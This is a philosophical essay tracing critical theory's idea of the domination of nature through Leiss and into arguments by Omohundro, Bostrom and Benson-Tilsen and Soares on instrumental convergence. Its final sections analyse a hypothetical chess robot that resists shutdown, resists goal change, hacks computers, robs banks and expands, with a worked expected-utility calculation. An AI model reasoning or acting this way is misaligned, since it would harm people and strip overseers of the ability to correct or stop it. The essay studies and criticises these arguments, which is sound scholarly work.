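In *Natureza e dominação social*, a dissertation for the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, Sousa (2023) separates the question of how domination began from the question of why it continues. He accepts that Horkheimer and Adorno offer a natural history of reason, in which the control of nature drives civilisation forward and rule over people grows with it. But the origin of a form of rule may not explain its survival. A village on a flood plain might give one family the right to conscript labour for the dyke, and a century later, after the river has moved, the family might still conscript labour because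 it profits from doing so. Sousa thinks technical progress has made social domination obsolete by making a society of abundance possible, and that domination persists because the modern economy directs that progress towards the reproduction of capital.

This is the most persuasive way to reconcile the two sets of passages, and it keeps the book's prehistory, which many sympathetic readers would like to discard. On this reading, however, people would escape only their domination by one another. They would have to continue mastering nature, because that produces the abundance that makes masters unnecessary.

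### Remembering nature

Horkheimer and Adorno place their hope in the "remembrance of nature within the subject", by which they mean that a thinker can remember where the force of her thinking comes from. They do not mean a mystical union with nature, which they call a deception because thinking separates things in order to grasp them. Logic feels compelling, in that a claim is either true or false and a conclusion follows whether or not anyone likes it. Horkheimer and Adorno believe this compulsion continues an older one, the choice between surviving and perishing. On this view, people who pride themselves on having left nature behind by reasoning are still acting out a natural fear without recognising it.

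Suppose the farmer is planning her fifth barn. Through remembrance, she would notice that her urgency comes from a winter when her family went hungry, though that winter is long past. She could then ask whether she wants the barn, without having to give up arithmetic or put away the spade. Horkheimer and Adorno write that a mind which modestly admits to being power loses the claim to mastery that had enslaved it to nature. They add that the capacity to stand back from things, which made domination possible, also allows people to measure the injustice it perpetuates.

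It is hard to see how this could be enough. A farmer who has understood her fear may still lose her land to neighbours who have not understood theirs. Horkheimer and Adorno say that any practice capable of overturning the existing order depends on theory that keeps thought from becoming rigid. This makes remembrance a condition of change, but they do not describe the change itself. They knew that something was missing, and they tried to find an approach for a sequel in four discussions, the records of which Crane translates in *Rescue of the Enlightenment (October 1946)*. Horkheimer was still writing to friends about the sequel in August 1947, but they never produced it.

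### Habermas's charge

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt in the 1950s, argued in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that Horkheimer and Adorno's critique undermines the reason it depends on. An ordinary critic of ideology shows that a doctrine presented as true serves somebody's interest, for example that a theory of natural rank serves landlords. She can do this only if she trusts her own reasoning. As Habermas reads them, Horkheimer and Adorno extend the suspicion to reason itself, reducing it to the calculation of means and equating it with the exercise of power. But then their own reasoning is also an exercise of power, and gives nobody grounds for believing their critique. Habermas calls this a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of saying something conflicts with what the speaker says, as when a man announces aloud that he is mute.

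Henry Pickford, a philosopher at Duke University, reconstructs the argument that Horkheimer and Adorno contradict themselves in the 2025 anniversary issue of the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory. Anyone who asserts something claims that it is true, but they assert that every use of reason aims at power and none at truth. Telling a story about reason and leaving the reader to draw the moral would not avoid the contradiction, because drawing a moral also takes reasoning. Pickford compares them to a liar who explains how he came to lie, since the explanation is no more trustworthy than anything else the liar says.

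Habermas's argument works only if truth and power exclude each other, as Pickford points out, and there is little reason to think they do. A king may order a census to find out whom he can tax, but the count may still be correct, and his subjects may later use it to show how much he took from them. The argument also requires that Horkheimer and Adorno made the universal claim. The Institute for Social Ecology's essay denies this, arguing that they describe enlightenment and domination as entwined but not identical. The preface supports this view, since Horkheimer and Adorno assume there that freedom depends on reason, and nobody who thought reason was only domination would assume that. Still, Habermas's reading has some basis in the text, because they wrote that enlightenment is totalitarian and never said plainly what kind of reasoning they exempted.

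Axel Honneth, Habermas's successor in Frankfurt, defended the book as a disclosing critique, which uses stories and exaggeration to make familiar facts look strange, until readers see their society as sick. On this reading, the book isn't the kind of argument Habermas attacked, so it can't refute itself as a proof can. Honneth recognised that if the book only changes how things look, something else has to show that the new view is true. He made that depend on whether members of the society would one day accept it.

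Pickford tries to fill the gap with Aristotle's distinction between activities that end when they reach their goal, such as walking to Damascus, and activities that have no such end point, such as being healthy. A healthy person eats well as part of being healthy. Pickford thinks Habermas pictures reason as a "logical calculator" that accepts or rejects one proposition after another, with each step ending once the decision is made. The self-reflection that Horkheimer and Adorno wanted would be more like health, a lasting way of using one's mind that shows itself in particular judgements.

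This account explains remembrance better than treating it as another belief does. The farmer who notices her fear, for example, has not adopted a new belief about barns. But Pickford gives no test for whether someone in this state of mind judges well, and deluded people also see everything differently. He presents the account as a sketch, and it adds less to the defence against Habermas than Pickford's simpler point about truth and power.

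If Habermas's charge had succeeded, it would have shown only that Horkheimer and Adorno could not justify their hope, not that the hope was false. Habermas didn't think it was false. He held that people who talk in order to reach agreement use a communicative reason that is not a means of control. He could therefore treat technical control over nature as permanent and rule over people as avoidable. He had already drawn this distinction in the 1960s, in a dispute with Marcuse.

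### Whether a free society would have a different science

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse argued that the method of modern science leans towards domination, because treating nature as quantities to predict and manipulate produces concepts that are equally suited to managing people. He thought that in a peaceful society, scientists' hypotheses would remain rational but develop in a different experimental setting, and scientists would establish "essentially different facts". He still accepted mastery over nature, but distinguished a repressive kind from a liberating kind that would reduce misery, violence and cruelty.

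Habermas answered in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday in 1968. He began by dividing human action into work, which he also called purposive-rational action, and interaction. In work, people follow technical rules, and a mistake leads to failure, such as a ditch that does not drain. In interaction, they follow norms that they expect one another to honour, and others blame whoever breaks one. Technology belongs to work, so a revolution may change who owns a pump and what they use it for, but not what makes it effective.

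The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who studied under Marcuse, objected in "Marcuse or Habermas" (1996) that Habermas treats technology as neutral in its own sphere and so overlooks the social choices in its design. Elsewhere Feenberg gives the example of steamboat boilers, which killed many American passengers in the first half of the nineteenth century. Congress eventually imposed safety standards, and engineers came to regard a boiler that failed them as a bad boiler, so a norm about acceptable deaths became part of a technical specification. Work and interaction may still be different aspects of what people do, but if real machines involve both, the distinction can't show that a freer society would keep the machines it inherited.

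Habermas also relied on the conservative anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who argued that people have transferred the functions of the human body to tools in sequence, first those of the hands and legs, then the supply of energy, then the senses and finally the brain's guiding function. Habermas inferred that purposive action itself determines how technology develops, leaving no room for a qualitatively different kind of technology. But Gehlen's sequence describes which functions machines take over, not how the machines must be designed. A steam pump that drains a marsh and a basin that holds floodwater upstream both spare people the labour of bailing, but they affect the marsh's herons very differently.

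Habermas concluded from this that technology is a project of the human species as a whole, which people cannot give up as long as they have the bodies they have and must live by labour. Marcuse, who thought mastery of nature could be liberating, had no reason to deny this. But people who must live by labour need only enough control to live. That need justifies draining a field to grow food, but not draining the next marsh when the barn is full. Habermas's conclusion also depends on human bodies and their wants. It makes control a response to circumstances that every society has faced, which is a weaker claim than that control follows from having any goal at all.

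His last premise concerned Marcuse's alternative, which he took to be that people should treat nature as a partner instead of an object. He traced this hope to Jewish and Protestant mysticism and also found it in Horkheimer and Adorno. He argued that this attitude belongs to interaction and cannot replace technique. He also argued that people could not hope to communicate with nature as a partner while they still dominated one another in their own conversations.

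A person can do more than operate on a thing or converse with it, though Habermas is right that conversation can't irrigate a field. A farmer who leaves a strip of marsh undrained because herons nest there is neither treating the birds as material nor waiting for their consent. A biologist can use ordinary measurements to find out how much water they need.

This defence supports a weaker claim than Marcuse's. A hydrologist working for a drainage company who checked the biologist's measurements would get the same figures. Under other institutions, people might fund different research and reject designs that are now accepted, and over a century this could produce a science with rather different contents. But Marcuse never gave an example of a fact that holds in one society but not in another, and without one his "essentially different facts" amount to facts that nobody has yet had a reason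 to look for.

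## Leiss on domination of nature as power between people

Marcuse and Habermas disagreed about what would happen to nature in a free society, but both described "man" or "the species" as the one in control. Marcuse's student William Leiss questioned this in *The Domination of Nature*. He concluded that particular people control particular parts of nature, largely at the expense of other people, and that talk of human mastery keeps everyone from noticing this. If he is right, people pursue ever more power over the world because of their relations with one another, and they could stop if those relations changed.

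Leiss starts from the hopes that people in the seventeenth century had for the new sciences. Admirers expected the sciences to produce more goods and to free minds from superstition, so that people would control their desires and treat one another more justly. People got the goods but did not come to treat one another more justly. Leiss called this failure the "cunning of unreason". Denham traces the phrase to Hegel, who had written of a "cunning of reason" by which selfish passions end up serving rational ends. Leiss thought that the rational work of scientists had ended up serving conflicts that nobody had planned and nobody could control.

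### The history of the idea

In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed Christianity for the ecological crisis, partly because Genesis gives man dominion over other creatures. Leiss agreed that no original source of the idea of mastery was more important than Christian thought. But Europeans had been Christians for centuries before modern science began, so their religion alone could not explain why people in the seventeenth century became so much better at exploiting nature.

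Leiss found another source in magic. Dumain's (2009) reading notes, *William Fleiss, The Domination of Nature (1)* (the title misspells Leiss's name), summarize Leiss's account of the magus, the Renaissance magician who studied nature's hidden powers. Some of Descartes's contemporaries thought he was a magus. The philosophers Pierre Gassendi and Marin Mersenne worked hard to separate true science from the occult and to show that Christians could safely practise science. Leiss also discussed much older myths that connect metalworking with demons. He suspected that the fear in those myths survives in industrial societies, where people suppress it and it can feed fascism.

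Bacon made the ambition to dominate nature respectable by presenting it as the recovery of a gift from God rather than as pride. At the end of the *Novum Organum*, he wrote that man lost both his innocence and his dominion over creation when Adam fell, and that both could be partly restored in this life, innocence by religion and faith and dominion by the arts and sciences. Leiss also saw in this pairing an early version of the modern separation of facts from values. As Europeans became more secular, they kept the goal of dominion and dropped the goal of innocence, so they pursued power without the discipline Bacon had relied on to direct it.

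Leiss also compares Bacon's utopia, *New Atlantis*, with Thomas More's. More emphasised moral progress, while Bacon put a research institute at the centre of his island. Its members decide among themselves which discoveries to reveal to the state, and Bacon assumed they would do this responsibly. So even in Bacon's own picture of humanity regaining dominion over nature, a few dozen men hold the power and everyone else has to trust them.

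Over the next two centuries, writers came to treat mastery of nature and scientific progress as the same thing. In the 1830s the Saint-Simonians, a French socialist school, predicted that people would stop exploiting one another and exploit nature together. Marx was less optimistic, because he saw that people deal with nature through class struggle. But Leiss thought Marx had failed to foresee that technology could become a source of false consciousness, meaning mistaken beliefs that help keep a social order in place. Once "the conquest of nature" just meant more science, writers could use the phrase without saying who was conquering what, or for whom.

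Leiss did not accept that science had been a tool of industry from the start. Franz Borkenau argued in 1934 that early manufacturers, by breaking skilled work into uniform labour, had taught philosophers to think of matter as uniform too. Henryk Grossmann replied that philosophers had learned to quantify from machines, well before factories reorganised work. Leiss fully accepted neither account. He noted that Leonardo da Vinci was interested in machines more for diversion than for mastering nature, and that astronomers and mathematicians often had purely theoretical motives. So he warned against treating mechanics as inseparable from capitalism or from the wish to dominate. Horkheimer and Adorno had been less careful about this distinction. Leiss needed it because he wanted to blame the social use of science rather than science itself.

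### Scheler, Husserl and two meanings of mastery

Leiss judged that the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) had gone further than anyone else in thinking through the connection between science and power. Scheler sorted knowledge by whether it serves salvation, a person's own cultivation, or control, and he put modern natural science in the last group. He thought that even a physicist with no interest in power or profit works with a picture of nature that includes only what somebody could in principle predict and manipulate. He connected this picture with the rise of the bourgeoisie, who wanted power over things, whereas feudal lords had wanted power over people.

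Leiss's argument puts that last contrast in doubt. A merchant who buys a marsh gains power over the marsh and also over the villagers who used to fish there. Scheler explains why scientific knowledge is suitable for control, but he doesn't explain who will have that control.

Leiss next turned to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, a late work from the 1930s, Husserl argued that Galileo and his successors had built a mathematical description of the world of ordinary experience and then mistaken the description for the world itself. A farmer knows a marsh as a cold place that smells of rot and has ducks. A hydrologist describes the same marsh as a volume of water, a gradient and a rate of flow. Her description depends on ordinary experience like the farmer's, since somebody has to wade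 in and read the gauge, but people can easily come to think that only the numbers are real.

Leiss uses this contrast to separate two meanings of "mastery of nature." Scientists master nature when they bring many different phenomena under a coherent set of laws. Nobody loses anything by this, because a law of flow is available to everyone who learns it. In everyday life, mastery has meant what Leiss, as quoted by Denham, calls "more or less complete disposition over the available natural resources" of a region by a person or group that partly or wholly excludes others from the benefits.

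Leiss holds that scientific mastery changes character when people put it to practical use. He illustrates this with social scientists who borrow the methods of physics and lose sight of human behaviour. A river is a better example. Engineers on both banks can use the same equations and correctly calculate how high a levee will keep their own side dry. But each levee pushes floodwater towards the opposite bank, so the owners there build higher, and the flood that finally breaks through is worse than it would have been without levees. The landowners' purposes conflict even though the engineers' equations agree. This explains the broken promise fairly well. Bacon's heirs had no good reason for expecting the orderliness of science to spread to society.

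### The argument step by step

Leiss spreads his central argument over several chapters. It can be set out like this:

1. Only an agent that can form a purpose and carry it out can master anything, and humanity as a whole is not an agent of that kind.
2. When anyone does control nature, particular people or groups control it, and they shut others out to some degree.
3. These groups are in conflict and use their control of nature against one another.
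4. Each group has to extend its control to keep up with its rivals, so control grows beyond what anyone's needs require.

"Man's domination of nature" therefore refers to power that some people hold over others by means of nature. The phrase obscures this because "man" includes both the people who hold the power and the people subject to it.

C. S. Lewis had made much the same point in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). His examples were the aeroplane and the wireless, which their makers or owners can withhold from everybody else. Leiss mainly adds an account of how the phrase works as an ideology. In the preface to the 1974 paperback, which Dumain quotes, he says a primary function of the idea was to "inhibit the consciousness" of new forms of domination between people. He compares it with the social contract, an idea that developed alongside it. Philosophers who imagined society as a contract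 between equals made real inequality harder to see, and people who speak of humanity's victory over nature do something similar.

The claim that humanity is not an agent is mostly right, but it has exceptions, the best of which is the eradication of smallpox. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated vaccine, the United States paid for much of the campaign, and the World Health Organization coordinated it and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Nobody can be excluded from the benefits. Leiss could correctly answer that such cases are rare and that both superpowers kept stocks of the virus. Still, the exception shows that humanity's failure to act as one comes from its institutions and is not inherent.

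In this account, control outgrows need because of rivalry, which Horkheimer had already pointed to in 1935. Hobbes had said that people seek ever more power because they cannot otherwise secure what they have. A farmer might therefore drain the next marsh without being especially greedy, because she fears what her neighbour will do with it.

In the chapter on technology, Leiss adds that people do not submit quietly. He takes over Horkheimer's phrase "the revolt of nature", which Horkheimer used chiefly for outbreaks of crime, rebellion or madness among people whose impulses have been held down for too long. Leiss extends the metaphor to ecology. He thinks we may also speak of a revolt of external nature if industry damages the cycles by which soils, rivers and forests renew themselves. Engels had similarly warned that each conquest of nature has unforeseen effects that often cancel the gain.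 Irrigating a field in a dry country can illustrate both men's point. The water raises the water table, which brings up salt, and after some decades the field may grow less than it did before.

### A river, a seed and a settler

Americans used to say that man had tamed the Colorado River. Under the law of most western states, whoever first puts water to use keeps the right to it, so each state had a reason to build dams and canals before it needed them. California was growing fastest, and its neighbours feared it would claim the river before they could. In 1922 negotiators from seven states agreed to divide the water between an upper and a lower basin. They allotted no share to the Native American nations along the river. Arizona refused to ratify the agreement for two decades, and in 1934 its governor sent the National Guard to stop work on a dam that would supply southern California.

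The Colorado case fits Leiss's argument closely. The "man" who controls nature here is seven state governments, control of the water includes the power to deny it to others, and fear of rivals made people want dams early. But if rivalry had been the main cause of the building, the 1922 agreement should have slowed it, and dams went up for decades afterwards. Farmers and cities had their own uses for the water, whether or not anyone else wanted it. Leiss has identified one reason people extend their control over nature, but this case gives no reason to think it is the only one.

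A patented seed shows the difference between control of nature and power over people more clearly. Monsanto engineered a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers can replant the soybeans they grow, so the company also needed a patent to stop them. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the plants that survived spraying. In 2013 the United States Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had infringed the patent. The patent expired two years later, and farmers could then save that variety of seed, which still resisted glyphosate. The company's power over farmers had come from the patent, and it ended while control over the plant continued. This is encouraging for Leiss's politics, since he wants people to keep their technical powers and lose their power over one another, but it is a problem for his definition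 because it shows that control over nature can outlast the exclusion he builds into it.

The hard case for the view that mastery means disposing of resources and shutting others out is a settler on an island where nobody else lives or ever will. She drains a marsh and plants grain. Since there is nobody to exclude, this view implies that she has mastered nothing, which sounds wrong because she has destroyed the marsh.

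Leiss could reply that her spade and her knowledge of drainage came from a society, and so perhaps did her idea of how much grain is enough. Real settlers have also seldom found empty land, and many who described it as empty had just driven its inhabitants off. These are good points about history, but they don't settle the case, because we can suppose that she made the spade herself and that the island really was empty. The better reply is to concede that she controls nature but deny that she dominates it, because she takes what she needs and has no reason to take more.

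That reply depends on a prediction that the settler will stop, which Leiss's argument only partly supports. He has explained how rivalry pushes people past their needs, but he has not shown that only rivalry can do so. If the settler wants as much grain as the island can grow, she will drain every marsh on it even if she has no neighbours to fear.

The opposite case is a medieval lord who closes a forest to the villagers. By Leiss's definition he has considerable mastery over nature, but he cannot cure a fever or keep half his own children alive. Leiss came to feel this difficulty. In 1972 he wrote that the nature of everyday life had been an object of mastery at every stage of human development. He later held that people before modern times had hardly any real control over nature, citing how many infants died. Both statements can be true, but only because "mastery" means excluding people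 in the first and commanding natural processes in the second. His thesis that mastery is a relation between people is nearly true by definition in the first sense, but in the second it is a claim about causes and needs evidence of the kind the Colorado provides.

### The liberation of nature

Leiss, who called his last chapter "The Liberation of Nature?", thought that only conscious beings can be liberated in any literal sense, so the nature to be set free is human nature. He disagreed on this with his teacher, Marcuse, whom the environmental philosopher Katz quotes as declaring in *Counterrevolution and Revolt* that nature, too, "awaits the revolution".

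Leiss thinks people need to master their own conduct. They should control the irrational and destructive side of their desires and look for progress mainly in ethics, no longer letting technical innovation set the direction. He describes the goal as mastering the relationship between nature and humanity. Denham traces this wording to Walter Benjamin, a friend of Adorno's, who wrote in 1928 that nobody would trust a man wielding a cane who called the mastery of children the purpose of education. Benjamin said that education orders the relation between generations, and that technology should likewise order the relation between people and nature.

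Leiss defines liberation as a "nonrepressive mastery of nature", guided by needs that people have worked out together in free discussion. He doesn't ask anyone to give up dams or seeds. On the Colorado, everyone who depends on the river, including the nations left out in 1922, would settle what the water was for before deciding how many dams to build. Usually, engineers establish how much water they can store, and the states then fight over it.

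This view has two serious difficulties. The first is that Leiss seems to prescribe more of the self-command that Horkheimer and Adorno saw as an injury in the story of Odysseus tied to the mast. He can reply that it matters who imposes the restraint and why. A fisherman who helped to agree on a catch limit and understands the reason for it can restrain himself without treating his own happiness as a threat, whereas Odysseus's rowers, with wax in their ears, have agreed to nothing and do not know what they are missing.

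The other difficulty is worse because it comes from Leiss's own argument. If humanity cannot master nature because it is not an agent, it cannot master its desires either. Some people would have to do the mastering, which again raises the question of who they are and whom they exclude. Leiss's phrase "associated individuals" suggests that people can make themselves into an agent by building institutions that bind them all, as they briefly did against smallpox. But he says little about how groups already in conflict would come to build such institutions. A state that gives up its dams before its rivals do will lose the water, however well its citizens understand their desires. Murray Bookchin, the American social ecologist, thought that people would have to abolish hierarchy among themselves before they could stop dominating nature, but Leiss is less definite about what they would have to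 abolish.

### The later prefaces and the criticisms

Leiss later worked in public policy and wrote about risk communication. For a time he placed some hope in official boards that review dangerous chemicals, a modest version of mastering human conduct. He also stayed suspicious of grand phrases. *William Leiss on Technology* (Finlay, 1986) discusses a lecture in which Leiss called the "information society" a new name for some old tricks and traced the slogan back through older debates about technology.

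When McGill-Queen's University Press reprinted *The Domination of Nature* (1994), Leiss added a long preface defending the book's continuing relevance without changing its thesis. His new preface to *The Domination of Nature* (2023), titled "Eco-dominion", shifts the emphasis to the moral obligations of people living in the twenty-first century. Bacon took the word "dominion" from Genesis, and in 1972 Leiss had traced much of the trouble to the loss of the moral half of Bacon's scheme. By joining dominion to obligation, he seems to be trying to restore that half without relying on religion. This also changes the question somewhat, from who holds power over nature to what the holders owe. Because the obligation falls on everyone, Leiss is now writing about humanity at large, a usage he distrusted when he was younger.

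Interest in the theme meanwhile declined. In *The domination of nature*, Dahbour (2024) argues that the early critical theorists had worked out a political theory of the environmental crisis that environmental philosophers later neglected. Katz likewise finds that mainstream environmental ethics was slow to describe people's relationship with nature in terms of domination and liberation.

Critics of the book most often object to its treatment of nature. Denham thinks Leiss pays too little attention to how non-human systems work, and that his vision of human freedom assumes that ecological limits will allow it. She partly excuses him because few theorists had explored those limits by 1972, and because he did acknowledge that ecosystems can tolerate only so much. Katz asks instead whether nature itself could be freed from human domination, which is impossible on Leiss's account.

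Suppose all the farmers in a valley meet as equals, discuss their needs without pressure, and decide to drain the last marsh and share the grain they grow there. The marsh's herons die, but nobody has gained power over anybody else. If domination of nature is only a relation between people, the farmers have not dominated nature. Leiss could say that people who had really examined their desires would not choose this, and he may be right about most of them. But then the herons' survival depends on what the farmers happen to want.

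## Omohundro's argument that goals lead to resource acquisition

Leiss could explain why a farmer with rivals drains more marsh than she needs, but not why a settler alone on an island would do the same. Omohundro's argument applies to both because it does not depend on landlords, neighbours or the price of grain. It assumes only that the farmer or settler wants something that more land would help her get.

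Omohundro came to the subject through the problem of faulty software. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, reminded an audience of computer scientists that an overflow error had blown up a $500 million rocket and that another error had given 28 cancer patients too much radiation. He estimated that the average programmer produces about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that people should let machines that can model and rewrite themselves write software instead, and his own company was trying to build one. But he warned that it would be extremely dangerous to give such a machine the single goal of maximising its performance, as a computer architect would naturally do, because it would have no reason to avoid harming others and would try to take their resources.

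### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Most goals need physical resources.
2. With more resources, an agent can usually reach a better outcome.
3. A rational system takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility.
4. A simple goal includes nothing that counts against harming others.

If all four hold, the system will gather resources, and it will take them from people whenever that is the most effective way to get them.

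Physics supports the first premise. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, lists four resources that any computation or physical work uses: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. An agent needs some of each whether it wants to make money, play chess or bring about world peace. He describes rational machines as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A marsh contains matter and free energy under any form of society. Describing it only in terms of the four resources does reduce it to a bare substrate, which is what Horkheimer and Adorno had complained modern thinkers do to nature. The description leaves out everything else about the marsh, but this matters only if the agent's goal also gives those things no value.

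The second premise holds only "usually". An agent can leave spare resources unused, so having more need not make it worse off. At Stanford, Omohundro illustrated the benefit with a computer program. A program with more memory can run faster by storing answers it has already worked out, and in the extreme case it can look up every answer in a table. Each extra block of memory speeds it up less than the one before. The premise therefore doesn't establish how much an agent will acquire. A rational agent would stop when it had to give up more to get the next unit than the unit would add, so the stopping point depends on what the agent must give up for resources as well as on its goal.

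Omohundro defends the third premise with examples of irrational agents wasting what they have. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning petrol without ending up anywhere she likes better. Omohundro also describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew into it every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors did not live among shiny bumpers, but a machine that can inspect its own program could find such faults before they did any harm. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without such weaknesses must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro infers that self-improving machines of every design will end up rational in this sense. However, a perfectly consistent agent could have goals that require few resources,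 so the drive to acquire more has to come from the first two premises.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the argument with a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. He had used the example for years because it sounds harmless. At the 2008 conference in Memphis, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro then told the audience that chess machines could also do harm.

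Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot that compares possible futures has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't play chess afterward. Roboticists often tell nervous visitors that they can always pull the plug, but if the robot expects them to keep trying, it has reason to stop them permanently. It also has reason to break into other computers, since more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, since it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. It would resist being made to play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess. Omohundro told the 2007 summit that you build a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", since in the longer run most resources are in space.

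Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the first step to its simplest form: a machine that aims to play good chess should stop people from turning it off, because it plays no chess when it is off. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, while some adults in his audiences have objected angrily. The argument holds, at least if guarding the plug takes little time away from chess, but it covers only self-protection. Acquiring resources, for example by robbing a bank, takes a further step that depends on the odds of success.

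Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games with the computer it has, and 1,200 with a faster one that it could buy with stolen money. If the police catch it, they switch it off and it wins none. With a 90 per cent chance of getting away, the robbery scores

0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 0 = 1,080

which beats 1,000, so the robot robs the bank. With an 80 per cent chance the robbery scores only 960, and the robot stays at its board. If it could earn the money by giving lessons and still win 1,150 games, it would give lessons in either case.

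The calculation leaves out the bank's customers. The fourth premise explains why, but it only removes one reason against the robbery and doesn't supply a reason for it. Omohundro omits a condition when he writes that the robot will become a killer because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Murder must also be the robot's best available option, and it may not be, since killing one roboticist usually brings others to stop the robot.

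How much a robot gains from extra resources also depends on its goal. "As many games as possible" is open-ended, and a robot that only had to win on Saturday would have far less use for a bank's money. At the summit, Omohundro accepted that designers could try to give machines goals with built-in limits on resources, though he expected the pressure to acquire more to persist.

Omohundro gives two reasons why such a system would hurry to acquire resources. Getting them sooner lets it use them for longer and keep others from using them. The first reason applies to the settler on her island as much as to anyone. The second comes from the rivalry that Leiss described, and an agent without rivals would not have it. Omohundro does not separate the two, so his predictions about expansion depend partly on the system having goals and partly on it having competitors.

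Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others own. In his account, an agent would use domination only while it served its goals. Horkheimer and Adorno, by contrast, had described people for whom control had become the purpose of life.

### Drives and imperialism

In the abstract of the 2008 paper, Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". By this definition, a drive is a default tendency and need not involve an urge such as hunger. At Stanford, Omohundro said that designers can counteract a drive by choosing the utility function carefully. At the summit, Omohundro explained that they would have to do so because an agent loses something by ignoring a drive, and will therefore ignore it only if its goal rewards holding back. A chess robot that counted each injured person as a thousand lost games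 would seldom hurt anyone. It would still have a use for money, so its designer would also have to foresee the ways of getting money that harm people without injuring them.

Defined this way, the resource-acquisition drive is structural only in a limited sense. Most goals lead to it if nothing is added to them, but a goal with the right additions would produce it only weakly or not at all.

In the abstract of the longer paper that accompanied his summit talk, Omohundro writes that the drive to acquire resources promotes "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". Lenin had attributed imperialism to the needs of monopoly capital, which he considered a stage of capitalism. Omohundro uses the word for something a machine might do to play more chess. He doesn't argue that the two are the same, and the resemblance is loose, since empire builders also wanted subjects, taxes and glory.

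Omohundro's one social comparison is to American corporations, which have a mandate to maximise profit. He cites a documentary, *The Corporation*, whose makers applied a psychiatric checklist to companies and concluded that many behave like sociopaths. The comparison supports the critical theorists at least as much as it supports him. A company gathers resources because they serve profit, as Omohundro would predict. But it pursues profit alone because law, shareholders and markets gave it that goal, and a different company law could give it another. The chess robot's single-mindedness likewise comes from whoever wrote its utility function.

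### Bostrom's general thesis

Before he turns to convergence, Bostrom argues for his orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, nobody can rely on intelligent machines to have decent aims. Instrumental convergence still allows some prediction of what a machine with unknown aims would do. Bostrom names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping those goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources.

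Bostrom's version is more cautious than Omohundro's. He expects "many intelligent agents" to pursue these instrumental goals, whereas Omohundro wrote in his 2008 abstract that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Bostrom also assumes less about the agent's rationality. Omohundro expects machines to correct their inconsistencies, but Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Such an agent would still find energy and computers useful.

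Bostrom prefers to compare these instrumental goals to filing a tax return rather than to hunger, for the same reason he dislikes the word "drive". He describes filing as a fairly convergent goal "for humans in contemporary societies". People with every sort of ambition do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all of their ambitions, but nobody did it before there were tax offices. Although Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, it follows that a convergent goal can serve almost any purpose and still depend wholly on a social arrangement. To show that resource acquisition is different, one has to point to resources that agents would need in any society, such as Omohundro's four physical resources, rather than to the money his robot steals.

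Bostrom notices a similar dependence with technology. Mechanised looms benefited mill owners, but Bostrom writes that the Luddite handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them, because the looms would make their skills obsolete. When he says that agents will seek better technology, he means technology that is better for a particular agent, given its aims and its position among others.

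Bostrom attributes much human accumulation to social motives, but he expects a singleton with no one to impress to keep acquiring resources too, because how much is worth acquiring depends on what the resources can do and how much effort they take to obtain. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and self-copying spacecraft could make even distant supplies easy to obtain. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources elsewhere, to compute better uses for the planet and to defend it. The benefit of each addition might shrink sharply, but so would the effort needed to obtain it.

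He extends the reasoning to a goal that an agent can fully meet, such as making 32 paperclips. An expected-utility maximiser that has made them still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9 per cent sure and one more inspection would make it 99.99 per cent sure, the inspection adds 0.0009 of the value of success to its expected utility. If the agent has no better use for its time and loses no utility by inspecting, it will inspect, then build a better instrument and inspect again. A small penalty for resource use in the utility function would end this, so the example depends on an agent that pursues any improvement, however small, and gives no weight to the resources it uses.

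Bostrom argues well against the assumption that a solitary machine would seek few resources. He has not shown that the reasons an agent would have even if it were alone explain much human accumulation, and he largely agrees with Leiss about people.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) observe that people react to Omohundro's argument in opposite ways. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Others find such stories preposterous, or object that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that someone playing chess against a very strong program can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict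 its next move.

They then formalize the argument mathematically. They admit that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes explicit what the conclusion depends on.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are possible only for an agent that already has the right ones. Almost anything can count as a resource, including a machine or the means of reaching another region. The agent cares about the final state of the universe, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions:

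U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

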